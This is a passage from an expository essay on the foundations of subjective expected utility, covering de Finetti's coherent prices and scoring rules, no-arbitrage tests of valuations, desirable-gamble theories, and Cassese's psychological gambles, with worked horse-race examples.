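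The interviewer must also find sure equivalents and then use them as prizes in a further bet, so errors build up. Suppose that the person in the example understates both sums in the first two steps by 5%, perhaps because they enjoy having a sure thing, but makes the final comparison correctly. The midpoint of £100 and £0 then comes out as £28.35 instead of £25, an error of 13%. Each further average is calculated from the last one, so the error carries over. With a wheel, the interviewer could have asked a single question about even chances of £100 and nothing.

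Each test also requires new bets. Just to test £25, the interviewer needs [£100, £25], [£25, £0] and [£64, £9], and the last depends on the person's earlier answers. Because we cannot say in advance which acts we will need, the theory includes every simple act, meaning every way of assigning finitely many prizes to the states. Cassese's theory works with a smaller set of acts. All the same prizes must also be available in every state and have the same value in each.

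## Probabilities from prices that admit no sure loss

An older approach requires far fewer comparisons than the theories so far. It starts from the prices a person puts on whatever bets are available. If no opponent could use those prices to make the person lose money for certain, some probability fits all the prices.

### De Finetti's prices

Bruno de Finetti reached this idea in the 1920s, independently of Ramsey, and set it out in *La prévision* (1937). He denied that objective chances exist, so he could not use a roulette wheel as a standard. In his scheme, the person names a price for each bet. An opponent then decides whether the person must buy or sell at that price, and in what quantity. Pawitan and Lee compare this to sharing a cake by letting one child cut and the other choose. Someone who thinks a ticket is worth £60 but names £50 may have to sell it for £50, and if they name £70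 they may have to buy it for £70.

Suppose a person prices "£100 if One wins" at £50 and "£100 if Two wins" at £30. An opponent buys both for £80. One of the tickets must pay, so the person pays out £100 and loses £20 whichever horse wins. At prices of £60 and £50, the opponent would sell the person both tickets for £110 and pay out only £100. De Finetti calls prices coherent if no combination of purchases and sales produces a sure loss. (*Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (Cassese, 2023) uses the word for a different condition, which connects V with u.) The theorem is that prices are coherent exactly when each one is the expected payoff of its bet under some single probability. For tickets, this means the prices, as fractions of the prize, must add up as probabilities do.

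One objection is that the person who named £50 and £30 can refuse the opponent's bets. The risk of losing money also seems an odd reason to think a belief is faulty. Many philosophers conclude that the argument gives only a practical reason to have coherent beliefs. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, replies that de Finetti regarded probabilities as instruments for managing uncertainty, so a practical reason is the right kind.

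De Finetti later preferred a method without an opponent, because he worried that people facing one would name prices strategically. The person states a number for each event and receives a penalty equal to the square of the number's distance from 1 if the event happens and from 0 if it doesn't. Someone with a probability of 0.6 for One expects a penalty of 0.24 if they say 0.6, and 0.25 if they say 0.5 or 0.7, so they do best by stating their actual probability. Suppose someone says 0.5 for One and 0.3 for Two. Their total penalty is 0.34 if One wins and 0.74 if Two wins. Saying 0.6 and 0.4 would have given 0.32 and 0.72. I find this more convincing than the argument with an opponent, because the incoherent numbers do worse in every state even if nobody tries to exploit them.

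### Testing a list of valuations

Gilboa and Samuelson (2022), in *What were you thinking?*, turn de Finetti's theorem into a test for people who make decisions on behalf of others, such as fund managers and governments. They take the utilities as given. Each act a is a list of utilities, one for each state, and x(a, s) is its utility in state s. The decision maker also states a certainty equivalent c(a), the sure utility that they find exactly as good as the act. The question is whether there is one probability p such that, for every act on the list,

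Σ p(s)x(a, s) = c(a), adding up over the states s.

The answer is that p exists exactly when there are no weights λ(a), positive or negative, such that

Σ λ(a)c(a) > Σ λ(a)x(a, s) in every state s, adding up over the acts a.

If c(a) is read as the price of act a, a positive weight is a purchase and a negative weight is a sale. The left side is then the cost of a package of acts, and the right side is its payoff. The condition rules out packages that cost more than they pay in every state. Economists call this a no-arbitrage condition, because anyone who could take the other side of such trades would make a riskless profit.

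The person in the running example values the ticket on One, with utilities (1, 0), at 0.6, and the act [£25, £9], with utilities (0.5, 0.3), at 0.42. If they had valued that act at 0.45 instead, buying one unit of it and selling a fifth of a ticket on One would cost them 0.45 − 0.12 = 0.33. Together these trades pay 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 if One wins and 0.3 if Two wins, so the person loses 0.03 either way. Valuing the act at 0.45 implies a probability of 0.75 for One, which contradicts the 0.6 implied by the ticket.

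The fundamental theorem of finance is a version of this result. Financial economists assume that markets do not allow arbitrage and derive the existence of p. Gilboa and Samuelson start by requiring that a p exist and use the no-arbitrage condition to check whether a decision maker can meet that requirement.

### Why a probability exists

Valuations based on a probability p admit no sure loss. Buying any act at its stated value gives an average gain of zero under p, so every package also has an average gain of zero and can't lose in every state.

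For the converse, represent each package by its list of gains, one for each state. With two states, this is a point in a plane. Packages can be enlarged, reversed and added together, so their points form a flat set through the origin, such as a line. The lists that show a loss in every state form another region, which in the plane is the lower left quadrant. If no package falls in that region, the separating hyperplane theorem applies. It states that a flat surface can be placed between two convex sets that have no point in common. In numbers, there are weights q(s), not all zero, such that the weighted total of any package's gains is at least as high as the weighted total of any list in the losing region. Three steps turn these weights into a probability:

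1. The weighted total must be zero for every package. Otherwise a large enough multiple of some package, or of its reverse, would have a total below that of a list in the losing region.
2. No q(s) is negative. If one were, a list with a huge loss in state s and tiny losses elsewhere would have a positive total, which is higher than the zero of the packages.
3. Dividing each q(s) by their sum gives a probability p. By the first step, buying any single act at its stated value has an average gain of zero under p, so c(a) is the act's expected utility.

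Theorists have used separating hyperplanes for other kinds of data. Fishburn applied them to expected utility with known chances in *Separation theorems and expected utilities* (1975). In 1964 Dana Scott used them for people who only say which of two events is more likely. De Finetti had required such comparisons to stay the same when the same extra horse joins both sides. In 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found that this isn't enough. In a race with five horses, someone can obey the requirement and still make these four comparisons:

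| Less likely to include the winner | More likely to include the winner |
|---|---|
| Four | One, Three |
| Two, Three | One, Four |
| One, Five | Three, Four |
| One, Three, Four | Two, Five |

A person who holds a ticket on each group in the left column would pay a little to swap each one for the ticket beside it. But One, Three and Four appear twice in each column, and Two and Five appear once. The four new tickets together pay the same as the old ones, so the person loses the money paid for the swaps. Scott's condition rules out every such list of swaps, and with finitely many states a probability then exists.

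### Three acts that no probability justifies

In Gilboa and Samuelson's example, global warming has two possible long-run effects, and a fund manager must choose among acts with utilities (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1). The manager chooses the middle one and values all three at 0.4. With weights −0.5, 1 and −0.5, the values of the acts sum to 0, but their utilities sum to −0.1 whichever effect occurs, so no probability fits the manager's values.

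| Act | Weight | Weight × value | Weight × payoff, first state | Weight × payoff, second state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0, 1) | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Package | | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The package costs nothing and loses 0.1 in either state.

The other two acts, tickets on the two states, are enough to produce a contradiction, since selling both at 0.4 brings in 0.8 and costs 1. The same thing happens with the bettor who distrusts the race and matches each horse to a 40% chance. The sure act matters because the manager chose it. Under any probability, one of the two tickets has an expected utility of at least 0.5, so a sure 0.4 can never be the best choice. Wheeler's *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* attributes the three acts to the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld.

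With only two states, the value of one uncertain act fixes the probability, so any inconsistency shows up in some pair of acts. With three horses, every pair of values can be consistent when the whole set is not. If someone values a ticket on each horse at 0.4, any two of these values fit a probability, such as 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. All three do not, because buying the three tickets costs 1.2 and pays 1.

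### The manager and the sceptic

Gilboa and Samuelson describe the test as a debate. The manager wins by naming a probability that gives every act its stated value, and the sceptic by naming weights that produce a sure loss. By the theorem, exactly one of them can succeed, and anyone can check the winner's answer with simple arithmetic.

The debate also leads to another proof. The sceptic picks an act and claims that it is overvalued or undervalued, while the manager picks a state. If the claim is "overvalued", the manager scores the act's utility in that state minus its stated value. If it is "undervalued", the score has the opposite sign. A manager who picks states at random is in effect using a probability. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, either some random choice of states guarantees the manager an average score of at least zero, and so is a justifying probability, or some random choice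 of claims gives the manager a negative average score in every state, which amounts to a package with a sure loss.

The manager in the example can object to the rules because nobody knows the probabilities of the effects of global warming, and a manager who had used a single number would have had to explain where it came from. Gilboa and Samuelson accept this objection, and their main theorem is about a more lenient debate in which the manager may name a set of probabilities.

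A decision maker can also pass the test too easily. Gilboa and Samuelson point out that some beliefs would justify a pre-emptive strike on Mars. They suggest adding valuations that the decision maker must accept, so that only reasonable probabilities fit the list. Critics often read de Finetti as allowing any coherent belief, which raises the same problem, but according to Berkovitz he also expected people to reach their probabilities by careful reasoning from all their evidence.

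The test also establishes less than the theorems of Savage and of Anscombe and Aumann, which give a unique probability. If the only valuation is 0.6 for a ticket on horse One in a three-horse race, any split of the remaining 0.4 between the other two horses is allowed. But the test can be applied to just the few acts that someone has actually valued.

### What the stakes are paid in

De Finetti's argument adds up sums of money from separate bets, which is a problem when a person's utility is not proportional to money. The person in the running example would swap the ticket on One for £36 and the ticket on Two for £16. If they had to trade any quantity at these prices, an opponent could buy both tickets for £52 and collect £100, even though the person's beliefs are consistent, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

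The mistake is to assume that the £36 price holds whatever else the person owns. Someone who owns both tickets is sure of £100. If they sold the ticket on One, they would have only the sale price if One won, and the sale price plus £100 if Two won. So they would want about £65 for it, if the square-root formula continues above £100.

De Finetti knew about this problem, and the usual remedy is to keep the stakes small. If the person has £16, they would pay 59.6p for a ticket that pays £1 if One wins, and sell one for 60.4p. Both prices are close to their probability. But as the stakes shrink, people have less reason to think hard about their answers, which also worried de Finetti. His penalty method doesn't avoid the original problem if the penalties are in money.

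Gilboa and Samuelson avoid it by measuring everything in utility. On that scale the two tickets are worth 0.6 and 0.4, and no package gives a sure loss. But the utilities must be measured first, and "a fifth of a ticket" must be defined in units of utility, which people can't trade directly. One solution is to make the prizes chances of winning £100 on a roulette wheel, because every extra percentage point is worth the same to someone who obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Another is to use subjective mixtures. In either case, the test finds only the probabilities, after the utilities have been measured.

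Assuming the wrong utility function can give a misleading result. The bettor who values money proportionally and squares every probability also values the tickets at £36 and £16. If the sceptic assumes square-root utility, these values become 0.6 and 0.4, which sum to 1, so the bettor passes. To detect the squaring, the sceptic needs more than the two tickets. The act [£25, £9] is enough, because the bettor values it at £14.76, which has a utility of 0.384 on this scale instead of 0.42. Testing for expected utility is harder when neither utility nor probability is known, but in 2015 Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found a condition for it, using data on the amounts of money people choose to receive in each state at given market prices.

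### Combining bets without linear utility

Other theorists have changed the rules for combining bets. Cedric Smith in 1961 and Peter Williams in the 1970s let a person name a buying price and a higher selling price, as Wheeler explains. Someone who will buy a £100 ticket on either horse for £40 and sell one for £60 faces no sure loss, since the two tickets together pay £100, cost £80 to buy and bring in £120 when sold.

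A more general theory drops prices and starts from the set of gambles the person would accept. A gamble is a list of gains and losses, one for each state. In the standard theory of desirable gambles, the person refuses gambles that lose in every state and accepts those that cannot lose. They also accept any positive multiple of an acceptable gamble, and the sum of any two. The rules about multiples and sums make sense only if utility is proportional to money.

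Wheeler's slides for the talk *Function-Coherent Gambles* show what can go wrong. A coin toss adds 50% to your stake on heads and takes away 40% on tails, an average gain of 5%. If you start with €1 and leave the whole stake in for 30 tosses, you end with more than €4 on average. But the most likely result is about 20 cents, because one head and one tail together leave you with 1.5 × 0.6 = 90% of what you had.

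In place of the last two rules, Wheeler (2025), in *Function-coherent gambles*, converts gains and losses to utilities, combines those, and converts the result back to money. If the person accepts f and g, they must also accept the gamble

u⁻¹(λu(f) + μu(g))

for any λ and μ that are not negative, where u⁻¹ turns a utility back into a sum of money. Monotonicity and the refusal of sure losses complete the axioms. With u(x) = x, this gives the standard theory again.

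Suppose gains and losses are measured as fractions of the person's wealth, u(x) = log(1 + x), and the weights are 0.6 for One and 0.4 for Two. The person accepts a gamble that doubles their wealth if One wins and halves it if Two wins, because 0.6 log 2 − 0.4 log 2 is positive. They refuse the same gamble at 1.8 times the size, because they would lose 90% of their wealth if Two won. Doubling the utilities instead of the money gives a gamble that multiplies or divides their wealth by four, which they accept. Gambles that could lose more than the person's entire wealth have no utility on this scale. Wheeler's companion paper, *Function-Coherent Gambles with Non-Additive Sequential Dynamics* (2025), discusses this restriction.

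Wheeler's representation theorem states that the person accepts a gamble exactly when a weighted sum of its utilities is at least zero, where the weights represent beliefs and are unique except for scale. The axioms alone don't imply this. For example, a person could accept exactly those gambles whose expected utility is at least zero both when One has a probability of 0.4 and when it has a probability of 0.6. This satisfies all the axioms, but no single set of weights describes what the person accepts. The theorem needs a further condition, such as that for every gamble, the person accepts either that gamble or the one with the opposite utilities. Even then, u is an input to the theory, so an interviewer still has to measure it some other way.

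*Nonlinear desirability theory* (Miranda and Zaffalon, 2022) goes further by dropping u. It allows any consistent rule that takes the gambles a person accepts and returns all the gambles that this commits them to accepting. The rule's results must include the original gambles, must not shrink when the person accepts more, and must not change if the rule is applied again. The person must also accept gains and refuse losses. All payoffs are in money. The theory allows for Allais's choices, which standard desirability does not. Anscombe and Aumann's theory does not allow them either, since Miranda and Zaffalon had shown earlier that it essentially coincides with standard desirability once it allows sets of probabilities and utilities. In the nonlinear theory, however, beliefs and values cannot in general be separated. A probability and a utility function reappear in special cases, for instance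 when the rule combines gambles through a function u, as Wheeler's does, and the person accepts exactly those gambles that have positive expected utility or cannot lose.

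## Psychological gambles

Miranda and Zaffalon dropped the utility function to get a more general theory of bets, while Cassese's *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* keeps it and adds a second one. One function gives the value of each act before the person knows how things will turn out, and the other gives the utility of each consequence. The main result is a condition, close to de Finetti's, under which the first function must be the expected value of the second. The condition allows infinitely many states and unbounded utility, and it does not require the person to rank every conceivable act.

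### Two utility functions and a short list of acts

V(f) is the value a person puts on the act f, and u(z) is the utility of the consequence z. Better acts and consequences have higher values of V and u, respectively. Cassese takes both functions as given.

Most theories start with only preferences among acts. A sure £25 is a constant act, so the utility of £25 is the value of that act. This works only if the person can rank that act, and Cassese wants to allow a small set of acts that may leave out most of the constant ones. The value V of acts and the utility u of results then have no automatic connection. They may even belong to different people, as when an agent chooses among acts by V and the agent's employer judges the results by u.

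The list must contain two constant acts, one better than the other, which here are a sure £100 and a sure £0. For any act on the list and any event, the list must also contain the two acts we get by changing the prize in that event to £100 or to £0 and keeping everything else the same. The act with £100 must be at least as good as the act with £0. For example, if we start with a sure £0 and change the prize to £100 if One wins, we get the ticket on One. The list therefore contains a ticket on every event.

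Both functions are 0 for £0 and 1 for £100. For the person in the running example, V is 0.6 for the ticket on One and 0.4 for the ticket on Two.

### Betting on disappointment

Someone who plans an evening out with friends cannot know how it will go, because that depends on what the friends want, which restaurants are open and how the person feels that night. According to Cassese, such people form an anticipation and speculate on whether the outcome will be better or worse than anticipated.

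A bet on the act f pays one unit if the person gets something no better than f, as measured by V, and nothing otherwise. Someone who hoped for more than f is disappointed whenever the bet pays. The better f is, the more outcomes make the bet pay. If nothing on the list is better than £100, a bet on a sure £100 always pays.

Cassese uses these bets to reinterpret utility as a probability. An act's utility is the judged probability that someone who anticipates something better will be disappointed. A utility of 0.6 for the ticket on One therefore means a 60% probability of ending up with something no better than that ticket. The outcome may come from the person's own choice, a gift or some other process. Whether such a probability avoids objective chance is a separate question.

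A psychological gamble θ puts a nonnegative stake θ(f) on each of finitely many acts, with the stakes totaling at most one. Its payoff is the sum of the stakes on the bets that pay. For example, a gamble could put 0.5 on the ticket on One and 0.3 on the ticket on Two, leaving 0.2 unused.

| The person ends up with | Bet on the ticket on One | Bet on the ticket on Two | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
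| The ticket on Two | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| The ticket on One | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A sure £100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value of a gamble is the average of V weighted by the stakes:

V(θ) = Σ θ(f)V(f), adding up over the acts f.

The gamble in the table is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.42.

Cassese proves that two gambles with the same payoff always have the same value, because we can work out the stakes from the payoff. In the table, the payoff falls by 0.3 when the outcome becomes better than the ticket on Two, and by 0.5 when it becomes better than the ticket on One, so the stakes on those tickets are 0.3 and 0.5. Any gamble with the same payoff must put the same stakes on these tickets, or on acts that are just as good.

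This makes the averaging rule consistent, but it does not show that a person must follow it. We could instead value a gamble by the best act with a stake on it, a rule that would also depend only on the payoff. Cassese considered having the person rank gambles directly, with axioms like those that I. N. Herstein and John Milnor gave for utility in 1953. Averaging would then follow from the axioms, but he thought this would add little to the theory's behavioural foundations and make the role of coherence harder to see.

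### Simple and full coherence

So far u has played no part. It comes in when we suppose that the race is over and look at the consequence of each act. The value of a gamble in state s is

u(θ|s) = Σ θ(f)u(f(s)), adding up over the acts f.

The gamble above is worth 0.5 if One wins, because the ticket on One is then worth 1 and the ticket on Two is worth nothing. If Two wins, it is worth 0.3.

Cassese defines two ways in which V and u may agree. They are *simply coherent* if V is monotone, meaning that V(f) is at least V(g) whenever f has at least as much utility as g in every state. They are *fully coherent* if the same holds for gambles, so that V(θ) is at least V(η) whenever the gamble θ is worth at least as much as the gamble η in every state.

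The two horses show the difference. Compare half a stake on each ticket with half a stake on a sure £100.

| Gamble | Value if One wins | Value if Two wins | V with tickets at 0.6 and 0.4 | V with tickets at 0.4 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a stake on each ticket | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Half a stake on a sure £100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gambles have the same value in both states, so full coherence requires V to value them equally. Values of 0.6 and 0.4 for the tickets meet this requirement. Values of 0.4 and 0.4 fail, because the first gamble is then worth 0.4 and the second 0.5. Values of 0.6 and 0.5 also fail, because the first gamble is then worth 0.55.

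All three pairs satisfy simple coherence, because neither ticket is at least as good as the other in both states. A person who values every act at its worst consequence, and so values both tickets at nothing, also satisfies it.

Cassese presents full coherence as the natural extension of monotonicity, but it is much stronger. Someone who values each ticket at 0.4 can accept monotonicity and still value half a stake on each ticket at 0.5, because the tickets offset each other's risk. The averaging rule forbids this valuation, as independence does in Anscombe and Aumann's theory, so a person who rejects independence has the same reasons to reject the averaging rule. Cassese admits that gambles on several acts are more complex than single acts and that people may treat them differently, and he develops weaker forms of coherence for this case.

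### The theorem for finitely many states

Cassese's first theorem is that V and u are fully coherent exactly when

V(f) = Φ(u(f)) + ∫ u(f) dm for every act f on the list.

The integral is the expected utility of f under a probability m. The other term, Φ(u(f)), is zero for any act whose utilities stay within fixed limits, and Φ cannot be negative for acts that are never worse than £0. Given V and u, both m and Φ are unique. When there are finitely many states, every act's utilities stay within fixed limits, so Φ is zero and V is expected utility.

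The finite case has a short proof. Suppose first that V is expected utility with probabilities p(s). The value of a gamble is then

V(θ) = Σ p(s)u(θ|s), adding up over the states s.

A gamble worth at least as much as another in every state has at least as high an average, so V and u are fully coherent.

Suppose V and u are fully coherent, and let p(s) be the value of the ticket that pays £100 in state s and nothing otherwise.

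1. The numbers p(s) are probabilities. No ticket is ever worse than £0, so none of them is negative. With n states, a stake of 1/n on every ticket is worth 1/n in every state, which is also what a stake of 1/n on a sure £100 is worth. The two gambles must have the same V, so the p(s) add up to one.
2. V is expected utility for any act whose consequences are no worse than £0. Let k be the sum of the act's utilities over all the states, or 1 if that sum is less than 1. Compare a stake of 1/k on f with a gamble that puts u(f(s))/k on the ticket for each state s. Both are worth u(f(s))/k in state s, so they have the same V. Multiplying by k gives V(f) = Σ p(s)u(f(s)).
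3. If some consequences are worse than £0, add tickets to the act's side to cancel them. Suppose that an act has utility 0.5 if One wins and −0.2 if Two wins. Half a stake on this act and 0.1 on the ticket on Two are together worth 0.25 if One wins and nothing if Two wins, the same as 0.25 on the ticket on One. So half of V(f) plus 0.1 × 0.4 equals 0.25 × 0.6, and V(f) is 0.22, which is its expected utility.

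For [£25, £9], which has utilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the second step compares a full stake on the act with the gamble in the first table. Their payoffs differ because a bet on [£25, £9] pays nothing if the person ends up with the ticket on One, so the averaging rule alone allows the two to have different values. Full coherence requires V([£25, £9]) to be 0.42.

The proof closely follows Anscombe and Aumann's from 1963. In theirs, the person gets tickets on One and Two from a wheel, with chances of 50% and 30%. Here, the person puts stakes of 0.5 and 0.3 on the same tickets. Dividing by k corresponds to diluting the act. Anscombe and Aumann need reversal of order to replace [£25, £9] with the wheel, while Cassese needs full coherence to replace it with the gamble.

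If there are finitely many states, full coherence is also equivalent to the test in Gilboa and Samuelson's debate, where V(f) is the act's stated value. Cassese's theorem goes further when there are infinitely many states.

### Infinitely many states

The general proof uses a result from Cassese's *Conglomerability and the Representation of Linear Functionals* (2015). De Finetti introduced conglomerability, which here means that a package of positive and negative stakes can have a positive V only if it has a positive value in some state. *Complete and competitive financial markets in a complex world* (2020) applies the same result to markets. In that form, any additive rule that never gives a negative value to a nonnegative quantity is the sum of an integral and a part that assigns zero to bounded quantities.

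For bounded acts, rounding is enough. Suppose an act f always has a utility between 0 and 1, but may have a different utility in each of infinitely many states. Suppose also that there are ten tickets that each pay £100, the first if f's utility is at least 0.1, the second if it is at least 0.2, and so on up to 1. We can then compare a gamble that puts 0.05 on each ticket with half a stake on f.

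In a state where f has a utility of 0.57, five of the ten tickets pay, so the ten stakes are together worth 0.25, half of 0.5. A further stake of 0.05 on a sure £100 raises this to 0.30, half of 0.6. A stake of 0.5 on f is worth 0.285, which is between the two. The same ordering holds in every state, so full coherence places V(f) between two numbers 0.1 apart. With a hundred tickets the gap shrinks to 0.01, and as the steps get finer both numbers approach f's expected utility.

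The rounding argument fails when the utilities have no upper limit, because no finite set of tickets covers them all.

### A bubble in preferences

Suppose that someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. State n is the one in which this happens on toss number n, so states 1, 2, 3 and so on have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The act f has utility n in state n. Its expected utility is

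1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + … = 2.

A person can still coherently value f at 3. To show that 3 is too much, we would need a gamble that is worth at least as much as f in every state and has a V below 3. But every gamble on bounded acts has a highest value, and f exceeds it in all the later states. Valuing f at less than 2, however, leads to a contradiction. An act that has utility n in state n for the first ten states and pays £0 afterwards is never better than f, and its expected utility is about 1.988. Later cut-off points give values as close to 2 as we like, so V(f) must be at least 2.

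The extra 1 is Φ(u(f)). Cassese calls this a bubble in preferences, after financial bubbles, in which an asset's price exceeds the value of what it will pay.

*Infinite Previsions and Finitely Additive Expectations* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane 2013) uses the same act to extend de Finetti's theory of prices. Every price from 2 upwards is coherent, including an infinite one. An infinite price means that the person will buy the act at any finite price and sell it at none. An opponent who sells the act at 3 cannot guarantee a profit by adding bets on individual states, because the opponent can add only finitely many and the buyer comes out ahead in some later state.

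The person who values f at 3 must make some strange choices. One act on the list pays £0 in the first ten states and has utility n in each later state n. f is the sum of this act and the one that stops after ten states, so full coherence requires their values to add up to 3. The act that stops after ten states has value 1.988, which leaves about 1.012 for the other. The person therefore prefers this other act to a sure £100, even though it has less than one chance in a thousand of paying anything.

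A continuity axiom rules this out. It requires that replacing an act's prizes with £0 in some event changes the act's value by as little as we like, provided that the ticket on that event is worth little enough. The person above violates it, because replacing f's prizes with £0 after state 10, 20 or 1,000 always lowers its value by more than 1, even though these events are less and less likely. Cassese proves that, under full coherence, the axiom holds exactly when there are no bubbles. V is then expected utility for every act on the list.

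We need not assume that expected utilities are finite. An act with utility 2ⁿ in state n has infinite expected utility, and Schervish and colleagues show that its only coherent price is infinite. V takes only finite values, so a fully coherent person cannot have this act on their list.

### When only the ranking of acts is given

V represents preferences, but so does any other function that puts the acts in the same order, and the choice of function affects coherence. If the list consists only of a sure £100, the two tickets and a sure £0, the values 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0 are incoherent, while 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give the same order and are coherent. A person who says only that the tickets are equally good, and that both fall between £100 and £0, has made no mistake.

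Cassese's second theorem concerns the order alone. It applies to combinations of finitely many swaps, in any proportions, with u fixed. Each swap replaces one act with another that the person finds at least as good, and at least one swap is to an act they find strictly better. With finitely many acts and states, some V with the same order is fully coherent with u exactly when every such combination gives a net gain in utility in at least one state.

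Someone who prefers a sure £25 to the ticket on One, and also to the ticket on Two, would swap both tickets for two payments of £25. The tickets have a total utility of 1 whichever horse wins, and so do the two payments, because u(25) is 0.5. The person strictly prefers each swap, but the two swaps together gain them nothing in either state. No choice of V makes this ranking coherent, for the same reason that no probability justified the fund manager's choice.

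Cassese notes that the condition has the same mathematical form as the absence of arbitrage in a financial market. The acts correspond to assets, their utilities in each state to the assets' payoffs, and the swaps the person accepts to the trades the market allows. A coherent V corresponds to prices at which no one can make a riskless profit. Scott's condition for comparing events, described earlier, applies much the same idea to tickets.

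With infinitely many acts, the condition must be slightly stronger. Consider someone who cares first about the prize they get if One wins and uses the prize if Two wins only to break ties. If prizes come in whole pence up to £100, a coherent V exists, because a probability of 99.996% for One produces the same ranking. But if there is a prize for every fraction between 0 and 1, with that fraction as its utility, no probability produces the ranking. If Two has a positive probability, a large gain if Two wins outweighs a small enough loss if One wins, and if Two has zero probability, its prizes cannot break ties.

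Even so, no combination of swaps amounts to an arbitrage, because each swap this person strictly prefers gives them either a higher prize if One wins, or the same prize if One wins and a higher one if Two wins. But they would give up a ticket on Two for an act with a utility of only a thousandth if One wins, or a millionth, or any smaller positive amount. This is as close as we like to giving up the ticket for nothing, so the theorem also excludes combinations of swaps that come arbitrarily close to an arbitrage.

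The second theorem takes the utility function u as given, as Gilboa and Samuelson's test does, so an observer must measure utilities separately.

### How many acts the person must rank

In Anscombe and Aumann's acts, the chances of each prize can vary from state to state, as when an act gives a 50% chance of £100 if horse One wins and a 30% chance if Two wins. In a psychological gamble, the state determines which prizes are possible but not their weights. With stakes of 0.5 and 0.3 on the two tickets, the weights are the same whichever horse wins, and only the ticket that is worth £100 depends on the race.

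This difference in form matters less than it seems. If the list contains every assignment of prizes to finitely many states, gambles can reproduce every Anscombe–Aumann act. The example above is the same as a gamble with these stakes:

| Act | Stake |
|---|---|
| A sure £100 | 0.15 |
| The ticket on One | 0.35 |
| The ticket on Two | 0.15 |
| A sure £0 | 0.35 |

The acts that pay £100 if One wins have stakes totalling 0.5, and those that pay £100 if Two wins have stakes totalling 0.3. The saving comes from the short list and from never asking the person to rank the gambles, because their values follow from V.

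This can greatly reduce the number of acts to be ranked. In the earlier example, a bettor may stake $1 on the first or second of three horses or stay out, and Anscombe and Aumann's theory requires a ranking of 64 assignments of sure results and infinitely many assignments of lotteries. If the good prize is the best result, $9, and the bad prize is the worst, −$1, Cassese's assumption about the list requires 31 acts, but the proof for finitely many states needs only seven. These are the bettor's three options, a ticket on the second horse, a ticket on the third, a sure $9 and a sure −$1. The bet on the first horse already serves as a ticket on that horse.

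Psychological gambles reduce the assumptions needed for expected utility, but they require the person to supply numbers and not just a ranking. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* presents coherence between the two utility functions as the only assumption needed. That is fair only if we count V and u, and the acts that must be on the list, as part of the setting and not as further assumptions. When a person only ranks a short list, many probabilities may fit the ranking. For example, if someone has ranked only the ticket on One, the ticket on Two, the sure £100 and the sure £0, and prefers the ticket on One to the ticket on Two, their probability for One may be anything above one half and below one.

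Adding sure sums to the list narrows the range. If the ticket on One ranks between a sure £35 and a sure £37, and u is the square-root function, the probability of One lies between about 0.592 and 0.608. Anscombe and Aumann's theorem gives a unique probability because the ranking includes roulette lotteries with every possible chance of winning £100. Cassese leaves these lotteries out, so in his theory the same precision has to come from V itself or from more acts.

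Cassese's list is long when there are infinitely many states. Taken literally, it contains a ticket on every set of states, including sets that nobody could describe. Kopylov makes a similar complaint about Savage. Cassese points out that the proof changes prizes only on events of the form "this package of stakes is worth more than nothing", so it needs far fewer tickets.

A shorter list makes completeness easier to accept, since the person has fewer comparisons to make. Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. A shorter list also removes the need for utility to be bounded. In Fishburn's version of Anscombe and Aumann's theorem for infinitely many states, utility must be bounded. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, recounts how Fishburn and Savage discovered that Savage's axioms also imply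 bounded utility, which Savage had not foreseen. Wakker attributes this mainly to the requirement that the person rank every act. If utility is unbounded, some acts have infinite expected utility, and Wakker knows of no sensible way to rank them all.

Unbounded utility is therefore possible without psychological gambles. Wakker extends both Savage's theorem and Anscombe and Aumann's by letting the person rank fewer acts. They must still rank all the acts with finitely many different results, and some truncated versions of every other act they rank, which cap its best or worst results. Wakker also assumes truncation-continuity, which requires, roughly, that a high enough cap makes as little difference to an act's value as we like. This is close to the continuity axiom that removes bubbles. Cassese's set of acts can be smaller still, since it need not contain all the acts with finitely many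 results, but Wakker starts from a ranking and derives the numbers that Cassese takes as given.

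## Whether betting on anticipations avoids objective chance

Cassese introduced psychological gambles under a heading that ended "Anscombe and Aumann need not play roulette", and his theorem uses no roulette wheel. So he needs another reason to average the values of acts and another numerical scale for utility.

### Where the averaging comes from

*Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* uses the averaging rule for gambles as a definition, and the rule puts no restriction on what anyone chooses. If we square V, the person still ranks a sure £100 first, then the ticket on One, then the ticket on Two, then £0, but the tickets now have the values 0.36 and 0.16 instead of 0.6 and 0.4. We can average the new values as easily as the old ones. Gambles with the same payoff still have the same value, because Cassese's proof of this uses only the order of the acts.

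Squaring does destroy coherence:

| V | Ticket on One | Ticket on Two | Half a stake on each ticket | Half a stake on a sure £100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Squared | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.5 |

Both gambles are worth 0.5 whichever horse wins, so a fully coherent V must value them equally. The theorem therefore relies on coherence. Yet the person makes the same choices among the four acts in both rows, so whether V is coherent depends on the numbers we attach to those choices.

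With only these four acts on the list, other values for the tickets are coherent too, but adding a sure £36 rules them out. A full stake on £36 is worth 0.6 in either state, and so is a stake of 0.6 on £100, so coherence requires V(£36) to be 0.6. V therefore gets its scale from u, and since the person finds the ticket on One exactly as good as £36, the ticket's value is also 0.6.

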